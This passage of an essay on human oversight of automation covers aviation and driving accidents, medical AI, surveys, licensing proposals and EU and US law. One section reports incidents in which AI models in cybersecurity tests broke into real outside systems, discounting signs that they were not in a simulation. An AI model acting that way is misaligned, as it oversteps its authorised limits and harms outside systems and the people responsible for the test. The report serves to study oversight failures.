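The driver may have stopped watching because the car had driven itself well night after night and she had come to expect that nothing would happen. This may be a better explanation than Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which doesn't fully account for her inattention because she had been at the wheel for only 19 minutes and had stopped watching by choice. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). A second person might have told her to put the phone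 away. The test unit also had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak supervision of its drivers as a contributing cause. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only person convicted, but she was not an innocent person in a moral crumple zone, because she had neglected her job. Uber told investigators that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

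### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that pushes the nose down to prevent a stall. The software moved the tail for up to about ten seconds at a time. If the pilot countered it with a switch on the controls, it stopped, then started again five seconds later.

The pilots could cut off the software, so in principle they were on the loop. But Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, and the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 didn't know it existed. Their control column was shaking, their speed and height readings conflicted, and the nose kept dropping. The captain countered the software more than 20 times. Then he handed the controls to his copilot, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off.

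By March 2019 Boeing had told airlines how pilots should respond if the software pushed the nose down. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched off the electric motor that the software was using. By then they were flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. They switched the motor back on, the software pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed about six minutes after takeoff.

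The design relied on pilots to recognize the problem and react within about four seconds. A US congressional investigation found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator, long enough for the result to be catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence before either crash that pilots might not react in time.

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the software's design, the missing information, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's handling. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge of deceiving regulators about the software. A jury acquitted the only person prosecuted, one of Boeing's technical pilots. The redesigned software compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and can't push the nose down with more force than the pilots can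 counter. Pilots must also train for such failures in a simulator. Most of these changes make the machine less dangerous when pilots respond slowly, which seems wiser than asking them to respond faster.

### Petrov and Überlingen

Sometimes a person prevents a disaster by rejecting a machine's warning. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether it was real, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the US would not start a war with five missiles, ground radar had detected nothing, and he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

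Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. Much of the story also comes from his own later interviews. He said he was never sure he was right, and that his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log. His decision still illustrates what a person needs to check an automated system. He had a second source of information, some knowledge of how the system could fail, and a question he could reason about without calculating better than the computer. The Patriot crew lacked the first two.

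At Überlingen in southern Germany, people died because a crew followed a person's instruction instead of the machine's. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were on course to collide. Each carried a collision-avoidance computer. The two computers coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends, but they don't control the aircraft, and the pilots decide whether to follow the instructions.

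Fifty seconds before the collision, the computers warned both crews of nearby traffic. Seven seconds later an air traffic controller, who couldn't see the computers' instructions, told the Russian crew to descend. After another seven seconds, the computers instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the cargo crew followed its computer's, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the computers' instructions, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

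Either source of instructions might have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. Overriding one of two coordinated machines can be worse than overriding both or neither. A hospital could have a similar problem if a doctor changes a drug while another department's software is still adjusting doses as if she hadn't.

The controller was working two screens alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had shut down his main phone line and part of his warning system. A man whose wife and two children died in the crash killed the controller, and a Swiss court later convicted four managers at the controller's company. The aviation rules at the time were unclear about whether pilots should follow the controller or the computer. In 2003 the UN's aviation agency changed them so that pilots must follow the computer even if a controller disagrees, which makes more sense than leaving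 a crew to decide in 36 seconds.

### AI models that took real systems for a simulation

Petrov weighed the evidence against what his screen showed, which AI models have recently failed to do. Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

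The main safeguard was the barrier around the test, and nobody approved each of the models' steps. With the barrier missing, safety depended on the models' own judgment or on somebody noticing in time. A person would have helped only if she had been watching for contact with the outside world, and she would have had little reason to watch for it because the test was supposed to be sealed.

### The accidents that nobody investigates

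An accident report can explain how human control failed, often in fine detail, but not how often it fails, because investigators rarely study flights that land safely. Suppose an autopilot disconnects unexpectedly on 1 flight in 100,000, and crews cope with 99 of every 100 such events. Over 10 million flights, crews would suddenly have to take over 100 times, and one of those flights would crash. Investigators would publish a long report on the crash and perhaps nothing on the 99 flights that crews saved.

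The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the evening before the crash, but that crew switched off the electric motor and landed safely. The details became public only because the next flight crashed. Some Airbus crews had also lost their speed readings at cruising height before 2009 and survived.

The accidents that automation prevents are just as hard to count. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) states that the death rate among airline passengers has halved every decade. Automation is only one cause, along with better engines, weather forecasts and training. But the trend makes it hard to use these accidents as an argument for less automation in general. Deciding how much to automate requires rates, such as crashes per mile, which accident reports don't provide.

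The reports also vary in quality. The BEA had 1,300 recorded measurements and two hours of cockpit sound, while the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine exactly why the Patriot failures happened. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the right action look more obvious than it was at the time. In hospitals, a log may record that a doctor approved an order but not what she looked at beforehand.

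### What medicine could borrow

Aviation has responded to the takeover problem mainly by making pilots practise. Airlines encourage them to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low, and Ong and colleagues report that European rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical.

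Ong and colleagues, a group of eye doctors and aviation specialists, want hospitals to do the same by having doctors handle a minimum number of cases without AI and measuring how well they do. Hospitals could use the results to detect deskilling, such as the possible decline among the Polish colonoscopy doctors, and as a baseline for checking the AI. Britain already tests the people who grade images in its diabetic eye-screening programme, but Ong and colleagues note that most doctors never face such a check after their specialist exams. They also suggest teaching all clinicians how AI systems fail and keeping AI away from trainees until they have basic clinical skills, since a doctor can't fall back on a skill she never learned.

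Their most direct answer to Bainbridge is to simulate AI failures, so that doctors learn when to overrule the software, and to take the AI away without notice to see how the doctors manage without it. Simulated failures would give doctors practice they would rarely get otherwise. If sepsis software makes one dangerous error in 1,000 orders, a doctor who reviews ten orders a day will see one such error about every 100 working days, whereas she could see five in an afternoon in a simulator.

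Planted errors would be a bad idea on the ward because they could hurt someone. Bainbridge also warned that operators stop trusting a computer that is deliberately made to fail more often. Surprise breaks from AI carry a risk too, because patients would lose any benefit the software gives. A hospital could reduce that risk by withholding the software's answer only until the doctor has given her own.

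Ong and colleagues also recommend that pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they understand it again. A doctor could follow this rule with the sepsis software by going from automatic orders to suggestions, and then to the raw readings. The rule would not help with an error she doesn't notice, and she would need time to follow it.

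Patients vary more than aircraft do, and hospitals lack aviation's well-funded central bodies for enforcing safety rules. Automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use them beyond those limits. Nobody has set comparable limits for chatbots, which can give confident answers to questions they can't handle. Ong and colleagues offer their proposals as principles to adapt and report no trial of them in hospitals. The 48 hours of training come to 16 a year, or about two working days for every doctor, so hospitals would want to know whether it prevents enough errors to justify the time away from patients.

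## What the public, professional bodies and the law require

Evidence about errors can help decide how much to automate, but patients, doctors and legislators also have a say. Most patients and doctors want a person to make the final medical decision, and many laws assume or require that a person does. The law is less clear about what that person must do.

### What patients and doctors want

For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 58% viewed AI in healthcare positively, but 73% preferred decisions led by a physician, even if that meant slightly lower accuracy. Patients in worse health tended to view AI less favourably, although they may have the most to gain from fewer errors.

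In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults how they would feel if their own healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI in Their Own Health Care* (2023) reports that 27% expected AI to increase providers' mistakes, while 40% expected it to reduce them. Since 60% were uncomfortable, at least 33% were uncomfortable without expecting more mistakes. Pew ran the survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so attitudes may have changed a good deal since.

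For *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, Amann, Vayena and colleagues (2023) interviewed 34 stroke survivors, relatives and clinicians in Germany and Switzerland. Participants stressed the human relationships in care, but some hoped that software would be less swayed than a doctor by a patient's age or appearance. Some also foresaw automation bias, warning that clinicians might be less likely to challenge a program that advises them.

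Clinicians seem even more united than patients. Sermo's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up* reports that 99% of 116 US respondents agreed that physicians should retain final authority over AI-assisted clinical recommendations. Sermo, a company that surveys clinicians, collected the answers within five hours on 30 July 2026. It calls the respondents physicians, but they included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The survey's wording also makes agreement easy, because an "AI-assisted" recommendation already implies that a person is in charge. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, nobody in the same survey wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight.

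The clinicians were less strict when asked a more specific question. Only 42% thought a physician should always review AI recommendations before patients see them. Another 49% would let some go straight to patients in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and 9% would allow this in most situations.

Few doctors have much experience of using AI for diagnosis. The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians in early 2026, according to The ASCO Post, and the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% use AI at work. Only 17% of those users had it assist with diagnoses, EMARKETER reports. Nearly half of the physicians surveyed strongly opposed patients using AI to interpret scans or pathology results without a physician, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*.

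### Whether accuracy changes people's minds

Experiments suggest that evidence of medical AI's accuracy persuades some of the people who reject it. Such evidence should persuade those who reject it because they think it makes more mistakes.

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. One reason was that people believed a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

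In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked 2,675 Americans to imagine being a patient who could choose between a human specialist and an AI clinic. Overall, 47% chose the AI. Telling randomly selected participants that the AI had proved more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48. An effect of that size would raise a 45% share to about 55%, so many people would still turn down an AI they had just been told was more accurate. Whether the suspected illness was leukaemia or sleep apnoea made no clear difference.

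People's resistance to machines making decisions is harder to overcome when they see the decision as a moral one. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports this aversion in medical, legal, military and driving scenarios, even when the machine's decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to an advisory role or making it seem more expert showed some promise but did not reliably remove the aversion.

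Preferences like these are evidence about legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected by a decision have good reason to accept who makes it. A patient may refuse a treatment that would help her, so she may also choose a doctor who makes more mistakes than a program. If a hospital ignores such wishes, patients could lose trust in it and stay away, and then the program can't help them.

But a preference is weak evidence about safety. The patients in the 43-country survey couldn't observe how often their doctors were wrong, let alone how often a program would be. If most of a hospital's patients want a doctor to sign every antibiotic order, the hospital knows what they will accept but still has to measure whether the signature prevents errors. A majority also can't choose for everyone else. The 73% who prefer a physician could have one while some of the others choose the program, unless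 the law forbids it.

### What doctors' organizations want

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants doctors to keep control. In August 2026 it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society. According to the framework, individual tasks will change, but the physician's responsibilities, including clinical judgment and human connection, will stay much the same. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop." He doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

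The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly holds that AI should complement clinicians' reasoning and decisions, not replace them (*Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*, Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024).

Neither position is based on trials showing that patients do better when a doctor makes the final decision. Both organizations also represent people whose work autonomous AI might replace. Two of the people who argued for AI alone in JAMA in 2026 likewise have money in companies that might replace those workers. Whyte's better argument is that practising medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test, which is true but doesn't determine who should perform the test.

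Liability gives doctors a stronger reason to want the final word, because a family can sue them over the wrong antibiotic. EMARKETER notes that legal frameworks generally hold physicians responsible for exercising independent judgment when they use AI. Clinicians disagree about who should answer for such harm. In Sermo's survey, 29% put the main responsibility on regulators and 27% on physicians, while nearly 89% thought AI developers should share responsibility.

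### Licensing AI like a clinician

In April 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* in JAMA. Under their proposal, AI agents would need a licence, as clinicians do, to make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case.

Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate in all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and meet the same standard in any relevant specialist exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, much as a medical resident does, with human clinicians reviewing a set number of its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for a defined range of tasks in that setting. For instance,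 it might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but it would not prescribe without a clinician, and it would hand serious cases to a person. The licence would need renewal every year or two.

Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to set up an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, with certificates that bind the states. The reason for a new system is that the current one treats clinical AI as a device, which doesn't suit a chatbot that will discuss any symptom. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) points out that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks.

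The exams would probably screen out few systems, since models from 2024 already matched or outperformed doctors on many written cases. Most of the screening would therefore happen in the supervised period. If clinicians review 1,000 cases and find no fatal error, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Software can also change overnight, unlike a doctor, so regulators would need to decide which updates require a new period of supervision.

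The strongest part of the proposal is the requirement to test AI where it will be used. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program whose maker had reported good results. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on hospital patients in Michigan, it missed 67% of those with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

The Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, has proposed a rival plan for the states. Its model bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license AI separately for informational and autonomous roles and distinguish preventive care from critical conditions. It would also declare that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. Bergman would rather have states leave certifying clinical competence to the federal government and concentrate on matters such as supervision and enforcement.

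### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026, which lists five abilities that a system must give its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. On the sepsis ward, they might look like this:

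| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The doctor knows that the software often misses patients on beta blockers |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept its suggestions too readily |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows what a risk score of 70% means |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | She can order another drug without asking anyone |
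| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | She can stop new automatic orders without cutting off drugs that patients already need |

The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

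The requirement about automation bias is the weakest of the five, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The physicians in Pakistan did much worse with flawed advice than with good advice, despite their AI training. Another article requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum review time.

A developer can't avoid these duties by putting a doctor in the loop. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to classify them as low-risk.

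However, none of this applies yet. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026, largely because the technical standards that companies need were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as policing and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

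Some systems may never have to comply. A model of sepsis software that goes on sale in July 2028 falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Critics quoted in Soares's *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026) fear that companies will rush risky products to market before the deadline. Companies may not benefit from the exemption for long, since a medical AI model that nobody improves will soon fall behind its competitors. A bigger gap could open if a pending reform of the EU's device rules takes medical devices out of the AI Act, as Germany's association of technical inspection companies warns it could in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

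### The right not to face an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) examines what this means for patients.

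European data protection authorities treat a decision as "solely" automated unless a person is meaningfully involved, which means that she must be competent to assess the decision and able to change it. A doctor who approves every antibiotic without looking might therefore not count as involved, although a literal reading of "solely" would exempt any decision that a person had touched.

SCHUFA, a German company, calculated credit scores and sold them to banks, which made the final decisions on loans. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself could be a "decision", because a low one led banks to refuse the loan in almost every case. If doctors nearly always follow a sepsis program, a patient could argue that its output is the real decision. Van Kolfschooten thinks the ruling may allow this argument, but the case was about credit, and courts would probably have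 to look at how much weight the doctor gave the program's advice.

The right also has exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Decisions that use health data generally require explicit consent or a substantial public interest. When a decision rests on a contract or on consent, the patient can still ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the outcome. These safeguards do little for a patient with sepsis at 3 a.m., who may be too ill to consent freely and for whom a successful challenge could come too late. The GDPR also does not guarantee that a hospital will offer treatment without AI.

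Article 22 may still change. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early compromise text among member states had dropped a proposal to weaken it. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on wider data protection changes. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, so the existing Article 22 right still stands.

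### American rules for medical software and insurers

In the US, software that only advises clinicians is exempt from FDA regulation under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

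FDA guidance from 2022 gave a sepsis alarm as an example of software the agency regulates, because a doctor may not have time to check the reasons for an urgent warning. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to programs that recommend a single option when only one is clinically appropriate.

The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors who can check the advice will do so. The mammogram experiment makes this doubtful, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists who had the images in front of them.

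Software that diagnoses or treats patients without a doctor normally needs FDA authorization as a medical device, as the eye-screening system IDx-DR did. Penn LDI says the agency modelled its approach on the way it assesses hardware. That approach suits a fixed program with one job better than it suits a chatbot. Axios reports that in August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper that considered evaluating generative AI somewhat as medicine evaluates physicians. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Utah has already started its own prescription pilot.

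States have been stricter with insurers that use AI to decide what care to pay for. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. An insurer's software must also consider the patient's own clinical history. Texas bars automated systems from making these denials, even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each one personally and exercise independent judgment.

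These laws mostly allow machines to approve care. This makes sense when a wrong approval mainly costs money and a wrong refusal can leave someone untreated. But state insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans in which employers pay workers' medical bills themselves, and these plans cover most Americans who get insurance through a job.

### Weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The main American rule for them is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop.

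The directive also requires realistic testing. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before forces use them. Certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from this approval. Patriot in its automatic mode seems to fit that description, although a Patriot battery in this mode shot down the US Navy F-18 in 2003.

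No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A binding treaty that required meaningful human control would still have to specify how much a person must understand and be able to change.

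### Whether required oversight works

Many American states already required a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer could reject it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, describes how Cigna handled these reviews. A computer program flagged claims for tests or treatments that Cigna didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

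At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. If each had taken five minutes, Cigna would have needed about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the program was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews came after treatment. The figures don't show how many rejections were wrong. But nobody can exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the program's decisions.

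Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this kind of failure is to be expected. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies can do harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can adopt a system that nobody should use, point to the employee who reviews its output, and blame that employee when the system fails. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to accept the algorithm.

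Green's criticism applies to hospitals too, though not to every reviewer. His test would allow review by the specialists who checked an AI's classifications of bowel growths, since there is evidence that they reduced its errors. Human review can also have some value even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate, because it gives a patient somebody to argue with, provided the reviewer has time to listen.

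The best reply to Green is that institutions can make oversight effective. A hospital could cap how many orders each doctor reviews per hour and show the doctor the readings and allergy record behind every order. Doctors would need the authority to overrule the software without asking a manager or being penalized. The hospital would also have to audit the results, because doctors could still approve every order even with these measures in place.

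Counting overrides is a useful start. Suppose specialists check a random sample of the software's orders and find that 2% are wrong, but the doctors override only 0.1% of all orders. Even if every override is right, the doctors correct only 5% of the errors. A high override rate isn't necessarily better, since the doctors may be replacing good orders with bad ones. The specialists therefore need to examine both the orders the doctors changed and those they let through, without knowing which are which.

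Real oversight is expensive. Reviewing 200 orders a day at three minutes each would take a doctor ten hours. A hospital that won't pay for those hours should stop calling the doctor a safeguard and seek permission to run the software without her, so that regulators judge it as a system that decides alone.
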